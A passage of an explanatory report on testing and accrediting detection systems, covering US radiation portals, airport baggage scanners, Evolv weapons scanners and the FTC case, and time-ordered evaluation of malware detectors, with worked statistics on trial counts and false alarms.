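| 5 | 9 | 67% | 0% |
| 6 | 9 | 33% | 0% |
| 7 (hardest) | 9 | 0% | 0% |

The portal's average over all runs is 65%. Averaging within each level first, and then across levels, gives 71%. If the testers had made the extra runs at the three easiest levels instead of the three hardest, the same portal would have averaged 76% over all runs.

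A more useful conclusion from the table is that the new portal performs as well as the handheld device does on tasks two levels easier. This comparison still doesn't give the chance of catching a smuggler, because nobody knows how often each level of difficulty would occur, and smugglers would not choose at random.

### Field tests and cancellation

In January 2009 customs officers began testing the portals on ordinary traffic at ports and border crossings. The portals sent more trucks to secondary inspection than the old equipment, and the officers suspended the test after about two weeks. Engineers then raised the software's alarm thresholds. In a second test that summer, the portals referred about 70% fewer trucks than the old equipment, short of the required 80% reduction. The higher thresholds could have lowered the detection rate, so the 2008 detection results did not automatically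 apply to the revised software.

Most of the remaining referrals were false alarms for material that could be used in a nuclear weapon. Each one required a thorough inspection of the cargo, and GAO noted that repeated false alarms could make officers sceptical of real ones. One portal also shut down without alerting anyone. The old portals running alongside it still screened the trucks, but in normal use officers would have let trucks through unscreened.

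The department then gave up on using the portals for primary inspection. In a third test, in late 2010, the portals failed six of the ten criteria for secondary inspection. False alarms backed up traffic, and the portals sometimes could not run for a full day. Sometimes they would not start, which no simulation of gamma-ray spectra would have revealed.

The programme had spent roughly $230 million over five years, according to Government Executive's *Homeland Security cancels troubled radiation detector effort* (2011). The full plan would have cost $2 billion to $3 billion. Warren Stern, then the office's director, cited the National Academies' criticism of the tests and the arrival of commercial alternatives, and said some of the original requirements were no longer valid.

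One of those requirements was based on trucks passing through secondary inspection at 2 miles per hour, but customs officials said they could not hold trucks to that average. When GAO asked for the data behind this conclusion, the office had none. Truck speed was part of the portal's operational envelope, and measuring it at a few ports before writing the specification would have been inexpensive.

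The department's review of the programme drew 32 lessons. It recommended considering whether to alternate modelling and testing, deciding in advance when software changes must stop, and planning how to retest the software after any later fix. It also recommended that the authority responsible for operational testing help develop the test strategy.

False alarms remained a problem in a later programme to replace the old portals. HSToday reported that customs officials considered the new prototypes' false alarm rate unacceptable because it was higher than that of the existing equipment. The officials attributed the higher rate partly to requirements to detect improbable threats.

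## Airport baggage scanners: certified detection rates and software updates

Government laboratories test each model of airport baggage scanner against a written standard before airports can use it. This approval system is permanent, unlike the radiation portal tests, which served a single purchasing decision. The standards are largely secret, so outsiders usually learn only that a scanner passed.

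Newer scanners use computed tomography (CT), which combines X-ray images taken from many angles into a three-dimensional picture of the bag. Detection software separates the picture into objects and estimates each object's physical properties, such as density. It raises an alarm if these fall within a range that the authorities have set for explosives. Software that finds guns and knives relies more on shape, which it typically learns to recognise from labelled images.

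### Approval in the United States

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, oversees security at about 440 US airports. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) describes how TSA approves equipment. The agency first writes a detection standard for each type of machine. The standard lists the items the machine must find, the minimum probability of detection and the maximum false alarm rate. For explosives, it also gives a minimum mass and a range of densities.

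Government scientists prepare and scan samples of each new explosive. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory uses the data to propose a "region of responsibility", the range of physical properties within which the software must recognise the material. Any mistake in the samples therefore carries over into the standard and every scanner that meets it.

GAO reviewed seven assessments of explosive materials and found that five did not consistently document key steps, such as how laboratories prepared the samples. One did not include how the material was made, although this could affect whether scanners would detect it. A senior TSA official ordered new tests because no record explained the figures in an earlier standard, and the people who had approved it had left. TSA then wrote new rules for documenting such decisions, and GAO accepted an assessment from 2022 as evidence that TSA was following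 them.

Once a manufacturer has a machine ready, it goes through three stages of testing:

1. The department's Transportation Security Laboratory measures under controlled conditions whether the machine detects each category of explosive at the required rate. TSA calls this stage certification.
2. TSA's own test facility checks other requirements, such as reliability and ease of maintenance.
3. TSA installs machines at selected airports and evaluates them in realistic use.

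The first two stages are mostly verification and the third is validation. TSA then adds the machine to a list of products it may buy, the nearest equivalent of accreditation. Officials told GAO that testing with live explosives in airports was not feasible, so almost all the evidence on real explosives comes from the laboratory.

### The European process

European countries share their laboratory tests through the European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC), an organisation of national aviation authorities. A manufacturer applies to ECAC's secretariat, and a management group assigns the equipment to a test centre in a participating country. The centre follows a common test method, and the management group reviews its report. If the equipment meets the standard, ECAC publishes the result.

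ECAC's *Common Evaluation Process (CEP) of security equipment* stresses that each country's aviation authority still decides whether to approve equipment that passes. In the European Union, equipment that passes is automatically eligible for EU approval and a marking called the EU Stamp. Britain accepts equipment tested domestically or at centres that ECAC recognises, according to the government's *Aviation security screening approved equipment list*. TSA joined the CEP as an associated authority in June 2025.

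A newer ECAC standard covers automated prohibited items detection systems (APIDS), which search X-ray images for items such as weapons. By late July, ECAC (2026) had listed products from two developers as meeting Standard 1. SeeTrue's software passed in January on a scanner sold under the Analogic and Rapiscan names, and Smiths Detection's software passed in April on the company's own scanner.

Each entry lists the scanner models, the software version, the part numbers of the trays that carry the bags, and the document describing how officers should use the system. This format is a good model for the architecture part of an accreditation record because an airport can check its installation against it line by line. The entries contain no detection or false alarm rates.

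*Smiths Detection's automated prohibited items detector gains ECAC certification* (Bielby, 2026) reports that the Smiths software is approved for alarm-only screening, in which officers look only at the images of bags that set off an alarm. If the software misses a knife, no officer will see the image, so image screening cannot have a higher detection rate than the software.

### The case for secrecy and its costs

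TSA's detection standards are classified. The main argument for secrecy is that a list of threats, minimum quantities and required detection rates would show an attacker what an approved scanner is allowed to miss. Secrecy also makes it harder for manufacturers to tune their software to the test items, as the portal contractors did.

Because the detection standards and test results are secret, outsiders learn only whether a scanner passed or failed. They can't tell whether a standard demands 80% detection or 99%, or whether one approved product is much better than another. Independent researchers also can't repeat the tests, so the public depends on auditors with security clearances to find mistakes.

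Secrecy can also obstruct auditors. In 2025 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, Joseph Cuffari, carried out covert tests, in which investigators try to get simulated weapons or explosives past airport screeners. *A security warning, buried* (CBS News, March 2026) reports that the department restricted a key finding to 13 people, none of them in TSA's leadership. Cuffari wrote that the restriction had kept his office from properly discussing the findings with TSA, which would have to fix the problem.

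According to CBS News' *Noem and DHS watchdog feuding over classified airport security risk report*, Senator Chuck Grassley said that GAO could not obtain the report either. The department replied that it was confident in its layers of security and that TSA had run more than 1,000 covert tests within a year. Those tests can't replace outside checks, because TSA is testing its own screening.

### How many trials a detection rate takes

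The statistics behind a certified rate are public. If a scanner detects a threat with probability *p* in each independent trial, its chance of detecting all *n* threats is *p*ⁿ. For a scanner with a 90% detection rate, the chance of 29 detections in 29 trials is 0.9²⁹, or about 4.7%, and for a worse scanner it is lower. A tester who sees 29 detections in 29 trials can therefore report a rate of at least 90%, at 95% confidence.

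In general, *n* trials without a miss demonstrate a detection rate of at least *p* at confidence *C* when

*p*ⁿ ≤ 1 − *C*, or equivalently *n* ≥ ln(1 − *C*) / ln *p*.

If the scanner misses once, the tester has to add the probability of exactly one miss, which could fall in any of the *n* trials. The condition becomes

*p*ⁿ + *n*(1 − *p*)*p*ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 1 − *C*.

Further misses add further terms. At 95% confidence, the smallest sufficient numbers of trials are:

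| Detection rate to demonstrate | No misses | One miss | Two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The required number of trials grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − *p*), so cutting the permitted miss rate to a tenth takes about ten times as many trials. The confidence figure means that a scanner below the required rate would pass at most 5% of the time, not that a scanner that passed has a 95% chance of meeting that rate.

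A short test can also fail a good scanner by chance. A scanner that detects 99% of threats has only a 75% chance of getting through 29 trials without a miss. Planning 61 trials and allowing two misses reduces this risk to the manufacturer without lowering the standard. The same scanner then passes about 98% of the time, while one that detects 90% of threats still passes less than 5% of the time.

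The tester has to choose the number of trials and the number of permitted misses in advance. Suppose the plan is 29 trials without a miss, but after a single miss the tester extends the test to 46 trials and allows that miss. A scanner with a 90% detection rate then has a 7.2% chance of passing, up from 4.7%. The chance rises further if the tester keeps extending the test after each new miss.

The same formulas apply to false alarms, with harmless bags in place of threats. For example, a scanner would have to process 299 harmless bags without an alarm to demonstrate a false alarm rate of at most 1%. This evidence is much easier to collect, because an airport can measure its false alarm rate from ordinary traffic. US airports screened about 1.4 million checked bags and 5.1 million carry-on bags a day in 2019, nearly all harmless. Real threats are so rare that this traffic provides almost no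 evidence about the detection rate.

### Repeat scans and averages

The formulas assume that trials are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the odds for the next. Sending the same bag through the scanner again breaks this assumption. The threat, its position and the objects around it are all the same, so a scanner that found the threat the first time will probably find it again.

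Suppose a laboratory packs ten bags and scans each one 30 times without a miss. If it treats the 300 scans as independent, it can report a detection rate of at least 99%. But if the result depends entirely on the bag, the laboratory has run only ten trials and can report only a rate of at least 74%.

The truth usually lies somewhere in between, because random noise varies from scan to scan. With *b* bags, *m* scans of each and a correlation *r* between scans of the same bag, a common approximation for the equivalent number of independent trials is

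*bm* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*).

With a correlation of 0.5, the 300 scans give about as much information as 19 independent trials. More scans of the same ten bags could never raise that figure above 20. The laboratory would learn far more by repacking the bags with different contents and a different sample of the threat each time. An accreditation record should therefore give the number of separate bags as well as the number of scans.

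A scanner can also meet a requirement for its average detection rate while often missing one type of threat. Suppose a laboratory tests ten types of threat 30 times each, and the scanner detects nine types 99% of the time and the tenth 55% of the time. The average is 94.6%, so the laboratory should expect about 16 misses in 300 trials, which would demonstrate an average rate of at least about 92%. The scanner would pass a 90% requirement despite missing almost half the threats of the tenth type, and an attacker who discovered this would use that type.

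TSA's requirement that a machine reach a set detection rate for each category of explosive guards against this, although a category's rate can also hide a poorly detected explosive within it. TSA has ranked more than 300 explosive materials that attackers might use, and testing each one separately 29 times would take more than 8,700 trials. That figure allows for no misses and excludes the extra trials needed to make claims about many materials at once. Grouping materials with similar physical properties reduces the work, but it assumes that the software treats similar materials alike, which is less safe to assume of a neural network than of a rule written by an engineer.

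Authorities could publish some of these details without helping an attacker: the confidence level, whether every category has to pass separately, and how often testers repack the bags. But if they also published the number of trials and permitted misses, anyone could use the formula to estimate the rate the standard requires.

### Retrained software

A certified detection rate applies only to the software version that the laboratory tested. When a developer retrains a neural network, most of its weights can change, and the new version may misclassify bags that the old one classified correctly.

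Suppose a laboratory has stored 1,000 scans of bags containing threats, and the old and new versions of the detection software each detect 950 of them. The new version could still have gained 30 detections and lost 30 others. If all 30 losses were among the 50 scans of one type of threat, detections of that type could fall from 48 to 18 while the overall rate stayed at 95%. Testers therefore need to compare the two versions' results on each scan as well as their overall detection rates.

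Stored scans make such comparisons quick, but they are suitable only if developers have no access to them. If a manufacturer changes the X-ray source, the sensors or the method of building the three-dimensional picture, the software will receive images that differ from the stored scans, so new physical tests are needed.

ECAC's evaluations are valid only for the listed configurations, so a new software version is not covered until the management group accepts it. The group can endorse a change as not affecting detection, as it did in May 2026 for the Smiths system, whose entry now contains two software versions. ECAC marks changed details in blue in its public list, but the list doesn't include the evidence behind the endorsement. For a new tray design or a correction to the display, identical detection results on stored scans could be enough evidence. A retrained network will almost certainly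 give different results on some scans, so its developer should have to show that detection has not fallen for any category of threat.

Approval can lapse even if the scanner stays the same. ECAC's standards have expiry dates, and EU countries may not use equipment that meets only an expired standard. In the United States, a new threat can lead to a new standard, and existing machines may need new software to meet it. GAO found that developing, testing and installing technology for a new standard took between two and seven years. For one trace-detector standard, which required only new software, one manufacturer's update took four years and another's took seven. As of August 2019, all of TSA's fully deployed equipment met standards from 2012 or earlier. Strict approval of every version thus keeps airports on older software while the improved version waits.

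European regulators have also restricted equipment after approving it. The European Commission had approved a class of CT scanners, known as C3, on the basis of ECAC test reports. Airports with these scanners could let passengers carry larger containers of liquid. From 1 September 2024, the Commission reimposed the 100-millilitre limit at those airports because of technical issues (Passenger Terminal Today, 2024). In effect, it kept the scanners in service but narrowed their permitted use.

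The EU lifted the limit in July 2025 after recertifying the technology, and passengers at suitably equipped airports could then carry containers of up to two litres. *ACI Europe urges EU to reform airport security equipment certification* (Higgins, 2025) reported that the airports' trade body welcomed the decision but wanted faster, more unified certification. Passing laboratory tests had not permanently settled what the scanners could be used for, and the regulator needed a way to restrict one use of a scanner without banning the scanner itself.

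### Software from another company

Scanner manufacturers have traditionally supplied the detection software as well. TSA's *Open Architecture Roadmap* (2023) proposes standard connections between components, so that other companies can supply detection algorithms, displays or reporting systems. TSA hopes this will let its equipment detect new threats sooner.

SeeTrue's system is an early example. According to a press release carried by AAP, its software receives CT images from another company's scanner, searches them for prohibited items and shows alerts on the scanner's usual screen. The scanners already had separate ECAC certification for detecting explosives. The laboratory tested SeeTrue's software on the listed scanners, with the manufacturer's support and consent.

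The software would also have needed testing with each scanner, because two scanners can produce different images of the same bag, and software trained on one may perform worse on the other. An authority that wanted to approve six algorithms on five scanners would have to evaluate 30 combinations. Stored scans from each scanner could reduce the work if the standard image file contains everything the software needs. The radiation portal programme's attempt to swap software between contractors failed because its standard file lacked information the software needed.

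Updates are harder to manage when the scanner and the detection software come from different companies. The scanner manufacturer might improve its images for human viewers and unintentionally lower the software's detection rate. Neither company would necessarily notice, since the scanner would be producing good images and the software would be unchanged. The approval therefore has to name one party that must be told of every change to either product and can order a retest.

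### Performance after installation

Screening equipment can also perform worse as it ages. In 2015 and 2016 the Department of Homeland Security took some bottle scanners and trace detectors, which look for explosive residue, from airports back to the laboratory for testing. Some no longer met their requirements for detection, false alarms or both. TSA officials blamed poor maintenance and introduced stricter controls.

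Daily calibration would not necessarily have revealed the problem. For a checked-baggage scanner, an officer runs a test kit through the machine and checks that the kit's contents appear correctly on the screen. This shows that the machine works at a basic level, but GAO pointed out that a scanner could pass even if it had become worse at detecting explosives.

TSA now plans to review each type of equipment every two to three years. It can't use live explosives or harmless imitations, so it measures parts of the system separately, including image quality. TSA reasons that if the software is the certified version and the images are as good as they were in the laboratory, the detection rate should be the same.

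That is reasonable if someone has established how much the images can deteriorate before detection suffers. A neural network may be sensitive to changes that a standard image-quality test doesn't measure, so the limits would need rechecking after retraining. TSA said in February 2026 that it had carried out such a test plan for its body scanners and had a plan for measuring deterioration in its CT scanners. GAO had not yet assessed the results and still considered its recommendation only partially addressed.

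### Laboratory and checkpoint

Published covert test results look far worse than any plausible certification requirement. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover teams had got weapons or explosive materials through US checkpoints in 95% of attempts. Good Morning America reported that a second round in 2017 also went poorly, though a source told the network that the results had improved. These results are too old to describe today's equipment, and the tests did not measure the scanners alone.

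The department's inspector general at the time, Roth (2015), told Congress that the tests covered the whole checkpoint. The failures involved technology, procedures and human error. Government Executive (2015) reported that TSA's head, Peter Neffenger, also acknowledged weaknesses in the detection standards and in officers' training on the limits of their equipment. A scanner can miss an item that the standard omits and still meet the standard.

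A simple calculation shows how a good scanner can be part of a poor checkpoint. Let *D* be the probability that the scanner raises an alarm for a threat, *R* the probability that officers then find the threat, and *H* the probability that an officer notices it in the image without an alarm. The checkpoint stops the threat with probability

*DR* + (1 − *D*)*H*.

With invented values of 95% for *D*, 60% for *R* and 20% for *H*, the result is 58%. Raising the scanner's detection rate to 99% would increase the result only to about 60%, while raising *R* to 90% through better searches would increase it to about 87%. A covert test that records only whether the item got through doesn't show whether the scanner or the search failed, so the agency might buy new scanners when it needed to retrain its officers.

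To separate machine failures from human ones, investigators need to record whether the detection standard covered the item, whether the item went through the scanner, whether the scanner raised an alarm, and what the officers did next. They can check the machine's log for the alarm, and the laboratory can rerun a missed scan on the certified software. If the certified version detects the threat, the airport's scanner may have the wrong version or settings. If it doesn't, the fault is in the software, the images or the standard.

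Recent published results come from federal buildings, where the equipment and staff differ from those at airports. GAO's *Federal Protective Service* (2025) describes 27 attempts to bring in a bag containing a baton, pepper spray or a multi-purpose tool with a knife. Guards found the item 14 times (52%). Even if the 27 tests had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would be about 32% to 71%. In the protective service's own tests from 2020 to 2023, guards missed the items in about half of nearly 500 attempts.

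The service's records of those 500 tests didn't identify specific causes of failure that it could act on. In May 2026, GAO still considered its recommendations for better records and analysis unfulfilled. For airports, the inspector general's 2017 summary attributes failures to screeners, equipment and procedures but doesn't give the number for each. HSToday reported the same three kinds of weakness in checked-baggage screening. Because the test results are secret, outsiders can't calculate how much of the gap between laboratory and checkpoint performance comes from the machines.

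## Evolv weapons scanners: marketing claims and field results

Evolv Technology, a Massachusetts company, makes Evolv Express, a walk-through scanner that schools, hospitals and stadiums use to look for concealed weapons. Airports must use equipment that has passed government tests, but most of these venues can buy what they like. Evolv's annual report for 2025, *Form 10-K*, calls them "unregulated facilities". Early buyers had to rely mainly on the company's claims, a report from a university centre and their own on-site trials.

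Visitors walk between the Evolv scanner's two towers at a normal pace, with their coats on and their pockets full. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) explains that the system uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to detect the size, shape and composition of hidden objects. Evolv says its software has learned "signatures" that distinguish weapons from items such as keys and computers. If the software raises an alarm, a tablet shows the guard where on the body to search. When a weapon and an everyday object affect the fields in similar ways, reducing the risk of missing the weapon increases the risk of stopping a harmless visitor.

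Buyers mostly wanted shorter queues. With ordinary metal detectors, visitors line up in single file and hand over their bags and the contents of their pockets. In its publicity, Evolv quoted a school superintendent in Niagara Falls who said manual checks had taken up to an hour each morning. The company also advertised a 70% cut in labour costs.

Evolv's website also promised "Weapons-Free Zones", and its chief executive at the time, Peter George, said it had signatures for "all the guns, all the bombs and all the large tactical knives". The company reported that customers used the scanners to tag 93,000 guns and 83,000 knives in 2022. Those figures suggest the scanners find many weapons, but they don't give a detection rate, because nobody counted the weapons that got through.

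### The university test

In 2021 the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4), at the University of Southern Mississippi, tested Evolv's Express scanner at a stadium in Columbus, Ohio. In its public report, NCS4 gave the scanner 2.84 out of 3 and said it had detected many types of gun every time. In a longer private report, which the research firm IPVM obtained through a public records request, NCS4 gave it 1.3 out of 3 for large knives. The scanner had missed large knives in 42% of 24 walk-throughs, according to BBC News' *Manchester Arena's weapon scanning tech questioned*.

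As with baggage scanners, an average can hide one weak category. Nine perfect scores and one score of 1.3 average 2.83.

The test was too small to measure the detection rate for knives precisely. With 10 misses in 24 walk-throughs, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is about 37% to 78% if the walk-throughs were independent. They probably were not, since IPVM's Conor Healy said the scanner had missed certain categories of knife every time. But even a small test can disprove a claim to detect every large knife.

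Emails between Evolv and NCS4 show that an Evolv employee used tracked changes to delete the 1.3 score and a statement that the scanner did not detect knives consistently. NCS4 replied that it had not let Evolv edit the report directly and had used tracked changes to collect feedback. NCS4's *Operational Exercise* page lists the companies whose products it tests among the reviewers of its drafts. Evolv had advertised the test as the work of "a trusted, fully independent third party". Manufacturers can legitimately correct factual errors in a draft, but readers need to know whether they also influenced the findings.

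Evolv did not dispute the private report's conclusions. It said it told customers about the scanner's limitations privately, and argued that publishing them would show attackers how to evade it. That risk is a good reason to keep some results from the public, but not from buyers. The private report recommended "full transparency to potential customers". When the BBC later asked whether Evolv had told schools about the knife results, the company did not answer.

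Evolv also had to revise a claim about British testing. In February 2024 it announced that the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), a UK government agency, was among the testers who had found Express highly effective. The BBC found that the agency did not do this kind of testing. According to Silicon UK's *AI Security Company Backtracks On UK Testing Claims*, Evolv said it had changed the wording to "better reflect the process taken".

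### Sensitivity in schools and stadiums

In March 2022 the school district in Utica, New York, bought Evolv scanners for 13 schools as part of a $3.7 million system. That October a student at Proctor High School stabbed another with a knife that the scanner had failed to detect. The district's investigation concluded that the system "was not designed to detect knives", according to BBC News' *AI scanner used in hundreds of US schools misses knives*. Evolv's press releases had listed knives among the weapons the system could find.

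The district replaced the scanners at Proctor with metal detectors but could not afford to do so at its other 12 schools. Staff at those schools later found three more knives, each because someone had reported it.

Express has adjustable sensitivity, which determines how readily it raises an alarm. After the stabbing, according to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, school officials raised the sensitivity and the false alarm rate reached 50%. The FTC does not define that rate. If it means that half of the students set off false alarms, a school would need far more staff to search them. Suppose that 1,000 students arrive within half an hour and each search takes one minute:

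| False alarm rate | Searches | Staff needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 2 |
| 20% | 200 | 7 |
| 50% | 500 | 17 |

Evolv's scanners could deliver the short queues and labour savings it advertised at a low sensitivity setting, but raising the sensitivity could improve detection. A buyer needs all three benefits at the same setting, so an accreditation has to specify the setting and who may change it. Evolv's online service already gives customers data on their detection settings and alarms, so an assessor could check whether a school had kept to the approved setting.

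Scanners also operate under different conditions in schools and stadiums. Most stadium visitors may carry little more than a phone and keys, and the venue can ban large bags. Students bring laptops, binders and water bottles, all of which the FTC lists among the objects that set off the scanners. Because students bring the same things every day, a laptop that causes an alarm one day will probably cause another the next, and staff may stop taking the alarms seriously.

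Stadiums and schools also face different threats. A stadium worried mainly about guns might reasonably accept a scanner that misses some knives if the alternative is a slow checkpoint with a crowd waiting outside. The NCS4 test took place at a stadium, so even a complete and independent report on it would have been weak evidence for a school.

NBC Chicago's *FTC finds Evolv ‘made false claims,' ‘misrepresented' weapons detectors' capabilities* reported that scanners at the school district's high schools in Rockford, Illinois, had found five knives but had repeatedly raised alarms for laptops and other harmless items.

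In 2023 Evolv introduced a more sensitive setting meant to find more knives. The company warned that the scanner would still miss some, that false alarms would increase and that schools might need more staff. It also advised schools to add conveyor belts so that students could pass some harmless items around the scanner. Both changes call for new tests, because the setting changes the scanner's threshold and the conveyor belts change what students carry through it.

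Software updates can also change detection, which is why airport approvals name a software version. When Evolv released version 6.0 with "enhanced threat detection", it offered the update for all of the more than 2,000 systems then in use.

Evolv also uses some data from installed scanners to develop its algorithms. If a scanner misses a weapon and nobody finds it, the visitor's record will look harmless. Training the software on such records as harmless examples could teach it to repeat the mistake, so an accreditation file should explain how the company determines what each visitor was carrying.

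### The New York subway pilot

In the summer of 2024 the New York Police Department tried Express for 30 days, moving the scanners between 20 subway stations. It gave the results to City & State (2024), a news outlet that had repeatedly asked for them:

| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| Scans | 2,749 |
| False alarms | 118 |
| Knives recovered | 12 |
| Guns reported | 0 |

The police put the false alarm rate at 4.29%, which is 118 divided by 2,749. If each knife set off one alarm, there were 130 alarms in all, and the share that were correct was

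12 / (12 + 118) ≈ 9.2%.

Roughly ten out of eleven alarms were therefore false, even though fewer than one passenger in twenty caused a false alarm. A low share of correct alarms is normal when few people carry weapons. Whether it is acceptable depends on how much each search burdens passengers and police. ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns* noted that the police statement did not include how long each screening took, how many officers the scanners needed or how many riders refused.

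The pilot could not show how many weapons the scanners missed, because nobody knew how many had passed through. The scanners detected 12 knives, so if they missed *m* others, their detection rate for knives was 12 / (12 + *m*). The results are consistent with a rate of 100% (*m* = 0), 50% (*m* = 12) or 10% (*m* = 108).

The results are even less informative about guns. Suppose that one passenger in 10,000 carried a gun. A perfect scanner would have had about a 76% chance of finding none in 2,749 scans, because probably no gun would have passed through. A scanner that detected half of all guns would have had an 87% chance of finding none, and one that detected no guns would certainly have found none. Finding no guns is therefore poor evidence of either success or failure.

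Searching some of the passengers who did not set off an alarm would have helped only a little. If officers had thoroughly searched a random 300 of them and found nothing, then at 95% confidence as many as 24 people could still have carried weapons through undetected, twice the number the scanners caught.

Planting threats is much more efficient. Testers could have carried imitation weapons through the scanners at random times without telling the officers, while a separate team recorded each attempt. As with baggage scanners, 59 independent attempts without a miss would have demonstrated a detection rate of at least 95% for that type of threat. The testers would first have had to check that the imitations affected the scanner's fields as real weapons do.

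Pilots without planted threats are still useful for measuring false alarms, queues and staffing. But a school that runs one for a month may see short queues because the scanner's sensitivity is low, and may not notice the weapons it misses.

### Consumer law

On 26 November 2024 the FTC filed a complaint against Evolv, along with an agreed settlement. The first count accused the company of making false or unsupported claims about detection, false alarms, speed and labour costs. By Ferguson's account, the complaint alleged that Express did not reliably detect guns and knives at average sensitivity settings. The second count alleged that Evolv had helped NCS4 design the university test, worked with the centre to remove negative findings and sponsored luncheons at its conferences, without telling customers.

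A federal court approved the settlement in December. The order, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), bars Evolv from making claims about its products' performance unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" for them. Qualified people must have gathered that evidence objectively, using methods that their profession accepts as accurate.

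Evolv also had to let some schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023. The order excluded schools that had first run a pilot of at least 30 days, presumably because they had seen the scanner at work. That reasoning makes sense for claims about queues and false alarms, but an ordinary pilot would not have revealed missed weapons.

Evolv (2024) said it disagreed with the allegations and had admitted no wrongdoing. It described the case as a dispute about past marketing language and said the FTC had not challenged "the fundamental effectiveness of our technology". That is hard to reconcile with the allegation about guns and knives, but the case was settled without a court finding on how well the scanner works. Evolv paid no penalty, and the right to cancel covered about 237 scanners, or 4% of those installed.

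Even this remedy was legally disputed. Commissioner Melissa Holyoak, in her *Concurring and Dissenting Statement* (2024), supported the complaint but argued that the FTC had no power under the relevant law to create a right to cancel. Ferguson thought the FTC had that power, but only barely.

Consumer law can be enforced against sellers whose products need no official approval, but it is a weak substitute for accreditation. The FTC acted two years after the Utica stabbing. Its order covers what Evolv says about its scanners and sets no minimum detection rate, so the company can comply by making vaguer claims. Evolv had already changed "Weapons-Free Zones" on its website to "Safe Zones" and then "Safer Zones". Nobody can test the claim "Safer Zones" without knowing which weapons it covers and what the zones are being compared with.

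Evolv has continued to grow. Its website listed about 1,000 school buildings at the time of the settlement, and in April 2026 the company reported more than 1,500. It added 70 customers in the second quarter of 2026, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv Expands Weapons Detection Footprint as Customers Embrace Broader Security Platform* (2026). Evolv also sells an automatic bag scanner now, and says customers can run the bag and weapons scanners at higher sensitivity when they use them together.

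Shareholders sued over the marketing claims and over accounting errors that Evolv disclosed in October 2024. The company's *Notice of Proposed Derivative Settlement* (2026) describes a deal under which the board would discuss compliance with the FTC order at least once a year. The court scheduled a hearing on the deal for 21 October 2026.

More outside testing exists now than in 2022. Evolv lists evaluations by the TSA, a Department of Homeland Security laboratory and the National Safe Skies Alliance, and one that it commissioned. Authorized organizations can request the laboratory and Safe Skies reports from the testers, and customers can read the commissioned one under a non-disclosure agreement. A school district could ask for much better evidence than Utica had, but it would still have to judge whether the tests matched its students, threats and settings.

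### Accreditation before the sale

An accreditation for Utica would have begun with a statement of intended use, covering whether the scanners had to find knives as well as guns, what students would carry through them and how many staff would respond to alarms. Utica would then have asked, before buying the system, whether it was designed to detect knives.

An independent tester would next have planted each type of threat on people carrying ordinary school bags, with the scanner at the sensitivity the schools planned to use. The district would have measured false alarms among its own students at the same setting. It would also have needed to set acceptable limits for missed threats and false alarms before seeing the results, because changing the sensitivity can make a scanner meet either limit alone. Evolv could have commented on the draft report, but the tester would have kept those comments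 separate from the findings and given the district the full text.

The accrediting authority might have approved Express for finding guns at a stadium and refused it for finding knives at a school. It might also have approved Express for schools at a higher sensitivity, with conveyor belts and enough staff to search everyone who set off the scanner. The district could then have compared the full cost with that of ordinary metal detectors.

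Few school boards could run such tests themselves, but boards with similar conditions could share the results of one set of tests. Britain has part of a system for shared testing. *UK security firm Thruvision's threat detection system tested by NPSA* (2025) reports that the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) has a standard method for testing scanners that screen people without making them remove clothing or belongings. According to Thruvision, the NPSA confirmed that the company had followed the method and presented accurate results. The method covers "mass casualty threats", so a school worried about knives might need a further test.

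## Malware and intrusion detectors: performance that falls with time

Malicious software, or malware, changes faster than the guns and knives that walk-through scanners detect. It changes from month to month, partly because its developers rewrite it once security products start to catch it. Harmless software and ordinary network traffic also change. A learned detector can therefore get worse even if nobody changes it, so its operational envelope has to include time.

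Malware detectors classify programs. A common type for Android phones unpacks an app without running it and lists features such as the permissions it requests, the system functions it calls and the internet addresses it contains. The training program then learns which combinations of features are typical of malware. Network intrusion detectors classify traffic, usually divided into flows. A flow is the exchange of data in one connection between two computers, and the detector receives it as a row of figures, such as its duration and the number of packets sent each way.

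Far too much software is released for people to check by hand. *DRMD* (2025), which proposes a detector that can refer difficult apps to an analyst, cites estimates of up to 10,000 new apps a day in Google's app store and about 80 manual reviews a day at an average company. Researchers therefore take most of their labels from VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many antivirus programs. They typically label an app harmless if no program flags it and malicious if several do. The labels used as ground truth thus depend on the combined results of other detectors, and they can take about a year to stabilize.

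*McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) compared apps from 2013 to 2025 and found that the features of harmless apps had moved further from their 2013 pattern than those of malware. A detector could therefore produce more false alarms over the years even if attackers changed nothing.

### Time-ordered testing

By the late 2010s, researchers were reporting scores of up to 0.99 for Android malware detectors. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, showed that much of this came from the way they had chosen their test data. The scores were F1 scores, which combine the probability of detection *D* with the precision *P*, the share of alarms that are real:

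F1 = 2*PD* / (*P* + *D*).

The researchers collected 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious, a realistic share for Android. They then tested two well-known detectors, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, with the same apps divided in different ways:

| Choice of training and test apps | DREBIN's F1 | MaMaDroid's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All dates mixed at random | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Harmless and malicious apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
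| Training on later apps, testing on earlier ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Training on 2014, testing on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Only the last row resembles real use. Malware comes in families of closely related programs, and a random split puts members of almost every family in the training set. In use, a detector also has to classify families that appeared after its training. If the harmless and malicious apps come from different periods, the detector can learn to tell old apps from new ones, for example by the system functions available at the time.

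An unrealistically high share of malware in the test inflates the score further. Suppose a detector catches 80% of malware and raises a false alarm for 5% of harmless apps. With 10% malware in the test, its precision is 64% and its F1 is 0.71. With 90% malware, the same detector has a precision of 99% and an F1 of 0.89.

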